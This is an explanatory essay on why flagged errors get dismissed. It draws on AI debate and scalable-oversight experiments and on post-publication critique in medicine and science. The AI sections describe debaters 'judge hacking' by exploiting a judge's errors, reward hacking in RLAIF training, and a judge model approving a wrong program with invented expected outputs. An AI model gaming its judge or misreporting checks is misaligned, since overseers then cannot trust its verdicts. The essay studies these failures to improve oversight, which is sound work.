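# Why flagged errors get dismissed, and how to make critiques of AI outputs land

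## From a flagged error to a changed decision

A critique is a statement that a particular piece of work contains a flaw. Science and engineering rely heavily on critiques to correct mistakes, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on them too. People, and increasingly other AI systems, read a model's output and point out what is wrong with it. A correct critique leads to a correction only if somebody notices it, believes it, and changes a verdict, a text or a plan in response.

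*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) includes the full transcript of a case in which this went wrong. One model, gpt-oss-120B, wrote a program for a competitive-programming problem. A second copy of the model criticised the program, and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, ruled on whether it was correct. The problem asks how many points of an infinite grid someone must block to seal off a disc of radius n from everything outside it. The program takes the smallest power of two that is at least n and multiplies it by four. This gives the right answer for the three examples in the problem statement (4, 8 and 16 points for radii 1, 2 and 3), but for radius 4 it gives 16 when the right answer is 20.

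The critic correctly said the program was wrong, but gave false reasons. It claimed that the program multiplied the radius itself by four and that it printed 0 for a radius of zero, where the answer is 1. The program did neither. The critic even accepted the author's faulty formula as the true solution to the problem. The judge saw that the critic had misread the code, concluded that the code was therefore right, and approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99. In support, it drew up a table of test inputs that lists 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer for radius 10. The right answer is 56, so the "expected" figure probably came from the program's own formula. Elasky and colleagues fault the judge for inventing a special case for radius zero, but the program in their transcript does contain that special case. The judge's worse mistake was to infer that the program was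 right because the critic's argument was bad.

Another of their transcripts had the opposite outcome. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. It rejected totals below n, but it should have rejected all totals below 2n − 1, the smallest possible. A judge model that read only the program approved it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the same judge model had a claim it could test. It rederived the bound, tried a three-node request that neither side had used, found that the resulting tree had the wrong total, and rejected the program.

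A critic is the person or AI system that raises a critique, or flag. A recipient is anyone who must decide what to do about the flag, and a judge is a recipient who did not produce the work and rules on whether it is correct. A flag is valid if it identifies a real flaw; otherwise it is a false alarm. Uptake happens when a valid flag leads to a changed judgment, correction or decision. The grid program shows that validity depends on how closely one reads the flag. Experiments usually score only the critic's overall verdict on an answer. The flag was valid by that standard, but it would not have helped a programmer repair the code.

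### Who receives a flag

The author of the work is often the best placed to check a flag, but usually has the most to lose by accepting it. In AI training, this conflict can be explicit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the votes of a weaker AI judge as the reward. The judge ruled eight times on each solution, and the author and critic each received their share of the votes, so six votes for the author gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a version with a rebuttal, they prompted the author to argue against the critique as hard as it could and rewarded the rebuttal with the same share of votes, so the author gained nothing by conceding a valid point.

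In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered using a different agent at each step of an argument, so that the agent speaking seventh has no motive to defend a misstatement by the agent that spoke second. But the judge must then score individual statements in the middle of an argument, which can be much harder than deciding who won overall. An amateur, for example, can count the score of a finished game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

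An independent judge has no past work to defend, but may have little skill in the subject and little reason to try hard. Experimenters often pay for accuracy to give judges a reason to try. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. They paid $4.50 for about fifteen minutes and another $0.50 for the right answer, so a right answer raised the fee by a ninth. The AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments had no incentive to be accurate, because the researchers never updated it.

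Another recipient is the person who has already relied on the work, such as an engineer who shipped a product containing the faulty program or a doctor who changed a treatment because of a paper. The error may hurt this person more than anyone else, but accepting the flag means undoing something, perhaps with great disruption. They also have to work out whether their own decision is still sound, which it can be even if the flaw is real. A flag that would settle the matter for a judge may therefore only give them a reason to investigate. They may also never hear of it, because critics tend to address authors and judges.

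These roles can overlap. A company that builds an AI model, commissions tests of it and decides whether to release it is both author and judge. Once it has promised customers a release date, it is also relying on the work.

### Four stages and their product

A flag leads to uptake by way of four stages. The recipient sees it, meaning that it reaches them and they read it. The recipient checks it against the work, for instance by running the program on the input the critic names. The recipient accepts it, and finally somebody acts on it by changing the verdict, correcting the work or revising the decision. For valid flags, the share that gets all the way through is

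P(uptake) = P(seen) × P(checked | seen) × P(accepted | checked) × P(acted on | accepted),

where the vertical bar means "given that the flag has got this far".

In a hypothetical case, recipients see 90% of valid flags, check half of those they see, accept 60% of those they check and act on 40% of those they accept. Of 1,000 valid flags, they see 900, check 450, accept 270 and act on 108. About 89% of valid flags are never acted on, even though no single stage loses more than 60% of the flags that reach it.

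The number of flaws that lead to a change also depends on the critic's recall, the share of real flaws it flags. If a work contains 100 flaws and recall is 50%, about 5.4 flaws lead to a change. A very large improvement in recall, to 80%, raises this to 8.6, and perfect recall raises it to 10.8. Keeping recall at 50% and doubling the share of accepted flags that somebody acts on, from 40% to 80%, also gives 10.8. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them has the same effect, and the small ones have the most room to grow. Raising "Seen" from 90% to 100% would add only a ninth to the total.

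The factors also affect one another. If the critic reaches 80% recall by flagging everything that looks odd, recipients may check a smaller share of its flags. If that share falls from 50% to 30%, the number of flaws that lead to a change drops to 5.2, slightly below where it began.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that a critic can learn to detect flaws without soon learning to convince a judge of them. They kept the author model fixed and trained only a critic, using the known answers to the mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict, its reward rose only slowly. The two rewards are on different scales, so the size of the difference means little. The researchers also left the cause open. The judge's verdicts may have been too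 erratic for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have stuck too closely to its first assessment.

The formula counts only the flags that recipients check, which is an important simplification because recipients often accept flags on trust. If recipients in the invented example also accept 30% of the valid flags they see but do not check, uptake rises from 11% to about 16%. However, they will also accept more false alarms, because it is much harder to tell a valid flag from a false alarm without checking it.

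### Debate, consultancy and red teaming

Research on scalable oversight, the study of how weaker supervisors can check the work of more capable AI systems, focuses mainly on the acceptance stage. If a model's answer is beyond its supervisor's abilities, the supervisor cannot tell whether it is right just by reading it.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an answer in 2018. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's answer. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The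 judge does not have to know about passports at the start, because the debaters bring them up.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as their central claim. They illustrate it with a question no judge could answer unaided, which is exactly how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and so on until they are disputing a single number. The judge adds a few figures, tests whether that number is prime, and knows who was lying. Irving and colleagues also prove a more general result. Given perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations (polynomial time)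 can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in long games.

The outcome in the primes example depends on the last step, where the judge has to get one small thing right. Suppose a critic attacks every answer, and after hearing the attack the judge rejects wrong answers with probability d and right answers with probability f. An author then wins with probability 1 − f by giving a right answer and 1 − d by giving a wrong one, so being right improves the author's chances by d − f. That difference is 1 with a perfect judge and zero with a judge who cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one. In the second case, debate gives the author no reason to be honest, however good the critic is at finding flaws.

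Irving and colleagues assumed that lies are easier to refute than truths. They described this as an assumption about lying to a human judge in particular, called its truth in any given setting an empirical matter, and worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood may not be argued out of it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recall in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the original scheme also required judges to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. Together, the assumption and the rule imply that the best debaters never lie. But the judge decides whether a debater has been caught. The judge of the grid program caught the critic in a real misstatement, ruled against the critic, and so approved a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Whether judges do so varies. Carro, Mester and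 colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with no comparable gain for weaker AI judges in most settings. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for debaters winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

To find out whether a critic helps, experimenters need a comparison without one. They usually choose consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, with an even chance that the consultant must argue for the wrong answer. This puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer may mislead a judge it would otherwise have helped. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open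 consultancy, where the AI argues for its own answer. Their form of debate is also less adversarial than the 2018 version, because the critic may agree with the author.

A red team is a group of people or systems that looks for flaws in a product, plan or model before others find them. It may be excellent at detecting flaws, but often no independent judge rules on its findings. They go to the organisation that made what was tested, which must decide whether to spend money or time on them. Red teaming therefore depends heavily on the fourth stage. Debate experiments provide almost no evidence about that stage because they end when the judge gives a verdict.

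### What evidence from science can add

Science has a long record of what happens after the verdict. Researchers criticise published papers in letters, comments and online posts, which is called post-publication critique. Authors reply or stay silent, and journals issue corrections or, in serious cases, retractions, which are formal notices that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Later papers cite the work or stop citing it. Much of this is recorded in dated documents, so researchers can follow a criticism for years and see who changed course. Careers, grants and sometimes patients depend on the outcome, so the stakes are higher than in an AI debate experiment where a judge risks fifty cents.

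The most obvious limit of the analogy is reputation. An author who admits an error may lose standing, and a junior critic may fear a senior author's resentment. An AI judge that reads each case afresh has no standing to protect and carries no resentment over from earlier cases. Training can still give an AI author a motive to defend its answer, as the rewards used by Kenton and colleagues did, but a developer can change a reward far more easily than a profession can change its customs.

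Journals are also slow. A dispute over a paper can take months or years, during which other people build on it, while an AI critic can comment on an answer before anyone uses it. And science has no equivalent of the paid judge in an AI experiment. Editors rule on letters and retractions, but the paper may be one their own journal chose to publish, and nobody pays them a bonus for ruling correctly. Many critiques never receive a ruling. Elasky and colleagues could run hidden tests to learn whether a program was wrong, but for many disputed papers nobody ever settles whether the critic was right, so an ignored critique may have been valid or a false alarm.

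The rate of uptake measured in journals is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in an AI protocol. The reasons behind it may still apply in AI settings where they are also present. For example, a company deciding whether to delay a release over a red team's finding has a reputation at stake, while a judge model with fixed weights does not.

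## How authors and journals respond to criticism

Outsiders can check some criticisms of clinical trials against a public record, unlike in many scientific disputes. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to list in a public registry the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year or scores on a depression questionnaire. Anyone can later compare that list with the published paper. This matters because a team that measures many outcomes can report the flattering ones. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of twenty independent outcomes, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of appearing to work on at least one.

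*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked the reported outcomes against the planned ones for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It used CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed, as its standard. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial has begun if they declare the change in the paper, but 58 of the trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new ones per trial without declaring them as new.

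The team sent the journal a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, within the journal's deadline. They worked from templates and kept to the discrepancies, without commenting on the researchers' motives or on possible harm to patients. The journals treated these very similar letters in very different ways:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Form and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – |
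| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | In print, after 150 days on average |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Online at once, two later in print |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Online at once |
| Total | 58 | 23 | |

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They also said they didn't have space for every planned outcome, although their trial papers contained an average of 2.9 undeclared extra outcomes each. *JAMA*'s editors complained that letters from Goldacre and colleagues were repetitive and too vague about which outcomes were wrong. Goldacre and colleagues had put those details online because of the journal's word limit. They rewrote their remaining letters to cut the repetition and name every misreported outcome, but *JAMA* published none of those either, so vagueness was probably not the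 main obstacle.

The editors of *Annals* published the letters online but posted a warning beneath four of the five not to rely on the project's assessments. Goldacre and colleagues say that no trial team discussed its outcome reporting there afterwards. Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that *Annals* later began requiring authors to submit their trial protocols for publication. The journal told journalists that it had planned the change before the criticism.

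### What the trial teams replied

Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper with the same short title, Goldacre and colleagues sorted the replies into types, including "diversion" for answers that changed the subject. For example, the team behind a trial of blood-pressure drugs replied that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had worked on it for almost a decade. Other teams challenged the legitimacy of the discussion; one thought ordinary peer review was enough to improve science. Some asked to be trusted. The blood-pressure team wrote that its investigators had "no vested interests" beyond answering old questions about hypertension.

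Some teams made false statements about their own papers. One said its methods section explained that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the paper calls it a "co-primary outcome". Goldacre and colleagues called a final type of response "technical/rhetorical", meaning technical points that they thought served mainly as a defence. One team blamed the word limit for its incomplete account of two primary outcomes, but its paper also reported 16 unplanned outcomes.

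Eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, six of them with caveats or further mistakes about the rules. Another three apologised for the wrong error, saying they regretted not updating the registry, which would have made the plan fit the results. In terms of the four stages, journals published 23 of the 58 letters, authors accepted eight, and the *BMJ* corrected the outcome reporting in one paper, so uptake was 1.7%. If journals had published all 58 letters and still made one correction for every 23 published, they would have corrected only two or three papers.

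Goldacre and colleagues also wrote to the journals about the errors in these replies, and *The Lancet* published two of those letters. The other journals printed none, though two accepted some comments online, so the authors' replies usually ended the exchange. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that some teams may have had "motivated misunderstandings", meaning that they did not fully understand the rules and had little reason to learn them because they expected only one round of criticism.

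The critics coded the replies themselves, with a co-author who specialised in qualitative research. A neutral reader might have classified some replies differently. For instance, the critics classified the argument that a discrepancy did not affect the main result as a request for trust, but it can be a relevant defence. These judgments do not affect the counts of letters, replies and corrections.

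### Criticism in other fields

COMPare covered one kind of flaw in one field. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) looked at 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines. Of these, 123 (37%) offered no way to publish a critique of a paper, including 83 that belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, under whose guidelines journals should allow such debate on their own sites or an external one.

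Journals that accepted critiques often limited their length and how long after publication readers could submit them, with medians of 1,000 words and 12 weeks. All 15 journals in clinical medicine accepted critiques, but their limits were the tightest, at a median of 400 words and four weeks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* limited letters to 175 words, and *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to write. COMPare's researchers needed between one and seven hours to check a single trial, so a critic working alone could easily miss such a deadline.

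Hardwicke and colleagues then sampled 2,066 articles from 2018 in the journals that accepted critiques. Only 39 (1.9%) had a link to a critique. Because some journals may not link critiques to the papers they concern, the researchers also counted the critiques in a sample of the same number of items, and found about 5.9 for every 100 research articles.

The 39 articles drew 58 critiques. The median critique was about 250 words, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis. Few of the papers had available data, so critics often had little to analyse. Authors replied to 44 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their core claims were unchanged. Four replies included a new analysis and two included new data. Two critiques led to a correction.

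Authors do not necessarily answer criticism, even when a journal is more welcoming to it. The *BMJ* posts readers' comments online as "rapid responses", often within hours. *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research* (Schriger and Altman, 2010) discussed a study by Gøtzsche and colleagues of 350 *BMJ* research papers from 2005 to 2007. For 105 of these papers (30%), readers had raised a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. The authors responded in 47 of those cases (45%).

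Authors were no more likely to reply to severe criticisms than to milder ones, and their replies to severe criticisms were no more adequate. Two editors rated the severity of each criticism, and the average was 2.2 both where authors had replied and where they had not. The critics rated the replies much worse than the editors did, with an average score of 2.3 against the editors' 1.4, where a higher score is worse. The critics were not neutral about their own criticisms, so the gap does not prove that the replies were poor, but it does mean that how successful a reply appears depends heavily on who scores it.

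Authors are much more accommodating before publication. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* reports that authors whose manuscripts were accepted had made changes in response to 81.8% of reviewers' comments. Many of these comments were easy to satisfy, such as requests to fix spelling or reword a passage. Authors made changes for 51.6% of the comments that identified a problem with the methodology, and for 37.2% of those asking for different or additional analyses. These figures are probably too high for manuscripts in general, because authors who refused to make changes may have had their papers rejected. The threat of rejection is also a likely reason that authors are more accommodating at this stage, since after publication they can usually ignore a critic and keep the paper. Changing a draft is also less embarrassing than correcting a paper in public.

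### Why authors resist

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether scientists exaggerate that embarrassment. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had publicly concluded that it was probably false. Some imagined this happening to a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others to someone else's prominent finding. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean a worse reputation, participants rated their own reputations 2.87 on average and other people's 2.24.

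In some scenarios, the original scientist then posted a message admitting to having probably been wrong, and in others the scientist still believed in the effect. Participants who judged someone else rated the damage lower after an admission (an average of 2.09) than after a refusal (2.38). Those who imagined themselves in the scenario expected about the same damage either way (2.85 and 2.90).

Scientists therefore seem to overestimate how much being wrong will hurt them, but there is much less evidence that they overestimate the harm from admitting it. They misjudged the effect of an admission on only one of the study's four component measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work. They expected an admission to make colleagues more suspicious, while participants who judged someone else tended to be less suspicious after one. The participants were a convenience sample, recruited largely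 through Twitter, and were reacting to an imaginary event.

*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) also found that admitting error helps a researcher's reputation. In the study, 4,786 American adults rated the ability and ethics of a fictional researcher who had published an interesting result, then rated the researcher again after various events. When another scientist failed to replicate the result, the ratings rose if the researcher agreed that it might be wrong or ran a follow-up study, and fell if the researcher criticised the replication. Researchers who published their own failed replication gained 0.26 standard deviations in perceived ability and 0.44 in perceived ethics, while those who dismissed it lost 0.34 and 0.29. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers.

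*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, however, presents some of the survey evidence as a sign that authors' fears may be well founded. Ebersole and colleagues found that a failed replication could itself lower a researcher's ratings. An author cannot be sure that a good response will repair the damage. The psychology researchers in the sample also mostly preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, yet they thought the second was more likely to get and keep a job.

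Reputation is probably not the whole explanation, because people also judge their own arguments poorly when they have no public standing to protect. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked online participants to answer five short multiple-choice logic problems and explain each answer. They then showed each problem again with the participant's earlier answer, alongside an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and let participants change their minds. On one problem, they secretly switched the labels, so participants saw their own answer and argument as a stranger's and an answer they had never given as their own.

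About half the participants later said they had noticed. Of those who had not, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right answers, by 66% to 41% in the first experiment and 69% to 43% in the second.

The second experiment also measured how well people criticise an argument while writing it. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. Among those who later missed the swap, 20% changed a wrong answer and 24% changed a right one, so writing the argument did not help them tell the two apart. When the same people read their own arguments believing they were a stranger's, they rejected the wrong ones 26 percentage points more often than the right ones. This difference corresponds to d − f in the earlier account of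 debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It was about zero while people were writing their own arguments.

Excluding participants who noticed the swap may have affected the result. Discover pointed out that those participants tended to be better at the logic problems, so the rest may have been paying less attention. The swap also gave participants a new answer to defend. Those who had originally been right now mistook a wrong answer for their own, and about four in ten stuck to it against their own correct argument. Believing the answer was theirs may have been enough to make them defend it.

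### When the author is right to stand firm

Critics can be wrong, and an author who accepts a false criticism makes the work worse. When authors say their conclusions are unchanged, the criticism may be false, the authors may be stubborn, or the flaw may be real but too small to matter. Hardwicke and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, because they did not assess whether the replies were justified. Of their 58 critiques, 45 raised issues of interpretation, which a simple check often cannot settle. The *BMJ* study has a similar problem, because its editors rated how severe each criticism was, and a severe criticism can be false.

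COMPare comes closer to separating them, because anyone can check whether a paper reports a planned outcome. Goldacre and colleagues put their coding sheets online, where trial teams and editors, who had a strong motive to find errors, could search them. Goldacre's team learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies, a rate of 0.26%. The true rate may be higher, since this counts only the errors the team heard about, and the researchers behind the 31 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* never had a published letter to answer.

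The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. One concerned a test for the virus that the researchers had planned to report for the fourth week after treatment. The editors said the result was in the paper, but the figure they pointed to came from the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six objections. They were judging their own work, but readers can check the documents about the virus test.

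Documents cannot settle whether a discrepancy matters. The *Annals* editors argued that the discrepancies they had reviewed did not justify changing the interpretation of a trial, and COMPare did not test whether they did. Teams could also disagree with COMPare about what to count. One objected to treating each date on which it had measured depression and anxiety as a separate outcome, which is how COMPare found 21 undeclared outcomes in that team's paper. A team could therefore be right to keep its conclusions, but this does not excuse denying a clear discrepancy. In reply to a letter listing two missing outcomes and four undeclared additions, one team wrote that it was reassured to see the analysis confirm that its article was correctly reported.

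Trouche and colleagues have the clearest evidence, because their logic problems had known answers. Participants judged their own arguments better when they did not recognise them as their own, but they still rejected more than 40% of the correct ones. A judge who did not produce the work can also wrongly side with the critic.

### Who should decide whether a critique succeeds

The author should therefore answer a critique but not decide whether it succeeds. An author's knowledge of the work helps expose false alarms, and COMPare learned of its two coding errors from trial teams' feedback. The problem arises when a correction requires the author's agreement. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, warns that corrections which rely on the original authors depend on their objectivity and understanding of scientific procedures. The *Journal of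 Applied Psychology*, for example, resolves factual errors by publishing a one-page statement from the original authors.

Giving the decision to the journal's editor only partly solves the problem. As Brewin notes, criticism of a paper may also reflect on the editor who accepted it and on the reviewers that editor chose. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that journals hire an independent editor for critiques and publish every decision and the number of critiques they reject.

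In an AI protocol, the judge should be a person or model that did not produce the answer and gains nothing from approving it. The author model can reply, but its refusal to concede should not count as evidence that the critique is wrong, especially if training rewards it for winning, as in the rebuttals that Kenton and colleagues used. The judge should check the reply's factual claims against the work, and the critic should have a chance to respond to them, which COMPare's critics rarely had. A critique should also stay open if the author model ignores it, as authors ignored more than half of the substantive criticisms in the *BMJ* study.

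Trouche and colleagues tested people, and an AI model may or may not be easier on arguments labelled as its own. Developers can test this by showing a model the same argument under different labels. The case for an independent judge does not depend on the result, because a company that rules on a red team's criticisms of its own model still has a conflict of interest.

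## Whether corrections reach the people who relied on the work

People who used the work may never hear about a printed correction, because they have little reason to go back to the journal's website and look for letters.

Nobody records who changed their mind or their treatment, so researchers who study whether corrections reach readers mostly count citations. If a warning reaches readers and convinces them, the flawed paper should collect fewer citations than it otherwise would, or more of the papers that cite it should mention the problem. This measure is rough because authors may cite a paper for its method or as an example of a mistake, and citation counts don't show whether a doctor has stopped prescribing a drug.

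### What critical letters do to a paper's citations

In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected 3,144 letters written to criticise another paper. The letters appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS*, *Physical Review Letters* and the other *Physical Review* journals. Scientists read these journals widely, and editors or reviewers usually vet the letters, so criticism should affect a paper's citations here if it does anywhere.

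Critics tend to choose prominent papers. The average criticised paper in *PNAS* had more early citations than about 68% of papers in the journal. Because counting citations before and after a letter would therefore be misleading, Chen and colleagues paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field, published within a year of it, that had almost as many citations when the letter came out. They then compared how fast the two papers' citations grew. A paper that had 10 citations at the time of the letter and 40 three years later has a growth ratio of 4. If its partner's ratio is also 4, the letter made no visible difference.

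Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in citations between criticised papers and their partners in four of the five groups of journals. In the fifth, the smaller *Physical Review* journals, criticised papers gained slightly more citations, but Chen and colleagues say this difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Over the next five years, lead authors whose papers had been criticised published about as much, and were cited about as often, as similar authors who had received no letter. Authors who reply defensively to a letter may therefore be trying to prevent a loss that rarely happens.

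This is probably because few people see the letters. Only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised article in *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS* also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for the physics journals. Both shares fell over time. The letters were also mentioned far less in the news and on Twitter than the papers they criticised.

These figures are consistent with letters persuading many of the people who read them. Suppose 1,000 researchers would have cited a paper, 180 of them know about the letter, and half of those 180 decide not to cite the paper. The other 90 cite both. The paper then has 910 citations, and about 10% of them also mention the letter, as in the real data. The letter has persuaded half of its readers but reduced citations by only 9%, which could be hard to detect among a few hundred papers whose citation counts vary widely. Chen and colleagues also point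 to earlier evidence that psychologists revise their beliefs about a study when they see replications that contradict it.

The papers that cited both the criticised article and its critique tended to be closer in subject to the article than the papers that cited only the article. Specialists, who might have spotted the flaw unaided, are therefore more likely to hear of the dispute than outsiders, who have to take the article on trust.

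Critical letters published in the same year as the paper may have had more effect. In *Nature*, *Science* and *Physical Review Letters*, papers criticized this early tended to gain fewer citations than expected, though Chen and colleagues warn that this may be noise.

The study has two important limits. It left out papers that journals later retracted, the cases where criticism had its greatest effect. Chen and colleagues also did not judge whether the critics were right. If many of the letters were false alarms or concerned small parts of the papers, readers had good reason to keep citing those papers.

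### When the error is not in doubt

*Significant Error* (Cor and Sood, 2022) studies a mistake that anyone who knows basic statistics can check. If one experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the first is statistically significant, so researchers often conclude that the first effect is larger. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

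In 2011, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that 79 of 157 neuroscience papers making such a comparison made this mistake. They thought the mistake seriously affected the results of about two-thirds of the 79. Cor and Sood compared how often the faulty and sound papers were cited before and after the report. Over the first one to two years, the faulty papers gained about three more citations a year relative to the sound ones. After three years the difference was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign of a decline.

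They also took a random sample of papers that cited the faulty ones. Of the 97 they could use, one mentioned a problem. The flags were valid and had appeared in a prominent journal, but in a separate article about dozens of papers. Someone reading one of the 79 would probably have seen no sign of an error.

Even a formal notice on a paper may not reduce how often it is cited. In 2019, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey, Mark Bolland and others reported 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher to the journals that had published them, alleging data irregularities and unethical conduct, among other problems. The journals eventually retracted 23 of the papers, attached an expression of concern (a formal warning that a paper may be unreliable) to 38, put some other notice on 41, and left 70 without a notice. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers*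 describes a 2026 preprint in which the team compared citations of the papers with and without notices. Citations rose steadily in both groups, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and then fell at similar rates.

The journals had published their notices an average of five years after the papers, around the time that citations would have started to fall anyway. Without the 70 unmarked papers for comparison, the notices would have seemed to be working. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that, for retracted papers in the highest-impact quarter of journals, the median number of citations per year fell from 2.69 before retraction to 0.85 afterwards. It does not compare them with unretracted papers of the same age, so the fall could be due to ageing, retraction or both.

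The comparison with unmarked papers also has a weakness, because all 172 papers were by the same researcher. Readers who heard about one retraction may have started avoiding the rest, which would hide some of the effect of the notices. Jodi Schneider, who directs the Information Quality Lab at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was not convinced that the result would generalise. The team replied that the papers came from 65 journals and 25 publishers.

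Some readers do hear about retractions. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier analysis in which authors who had a paper retracted lost about 10% of the citations to their other work, or 20% if the retraction was for misconduct. A retraction can therefore damage an author's standing even while others keep citing the retracted paper.

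### Telling people directly

If people keep using flawed work because they don't know about the flaw, telling them should help. This matters most in medicine, where systematic reviews combine the results of many trials and clinical guidelines turn those results into advice for doctors. A single unreliable trial can affect both. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* traced the influence of 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials in their calculations.

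Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese bone researcher who died in 2016, fabricated data in dozens of trials of treatments to prevent fractures. According to Medical Brief, 88 reviews and guidelines cited 27 of Sato's retracted trials, and some of them had informed Japan's recommended treatments for osteoporosis. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of warnings that used these 88 publications. Two researchers first assessed independently how removing the retracted trials would affect each publication, and judged that the findings of 45 were likely to change, 39 of them substantially.

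The team then sent emails about 86 publications, leaving out two that had already been corrected. For each publication, it randomly chose whether to write to one author or as many as three, and whether to write to the journal's editor as well. Anyone who did not reply could receive up to three emails.

The team received replies about 44 of the 86 publications. They got a reply in 62% of cases when they wrote to three authors, and in 40% when they wrote to one. Including the editor made little difference (52% against 48%). A year later, authors or journals had corrected only nine publications. Emailing more people did not increase the number of corrections, and publications whose findings were likely to change were no more likely to be corrected than the others.

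That last result is worrying, because authors who had checked and found that the retracted trials didn't matter would have had a good reason to do nothing. If that explained most of the inaction, the corrections should have been concentrated among the 45 publications whose findings were likely to change. But nine corrections are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since even a six-to-three split between two equal groups could easily happen by chance. Also, every group in the trial received a warning, so some of the nine corrections might have happened anyway.

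A second, much larger trial tested RetractoBot, which automatically emails researchers who have cited a retracted paper. Goldacre, who led the COMPare project on misreported trial outcomes, helped build it. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly assigned 7,958 retracted articles to have their citing authors emailed and 7,963 to have no emails sent. In early 2024 they delivered 246,749 emails, about 31 for each article in the first group. They then counted new citations for a year, starting three months after the last email so that papers already in press would not affect the result.

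The emails had no detectable effect on citation rates (estimated difference between the groups −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). DeVito and colleagues suggest that reference-management software, which increasingly warns users about retracted papers, may already be having an effect. Such software would warn people about articles in both groups, so the emails would make less difference.

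The choice of outcome may matter more. RetractoBot emailed people who had already cited the article, and most of them may never have intended to cite it again. The next citation often comes from someone new who received no email. The trial therefore shows that warning past users does little to protect future ones, but not whether the recipients went back and checked their own papers, which is closer to what Avenell and colleagues measured.

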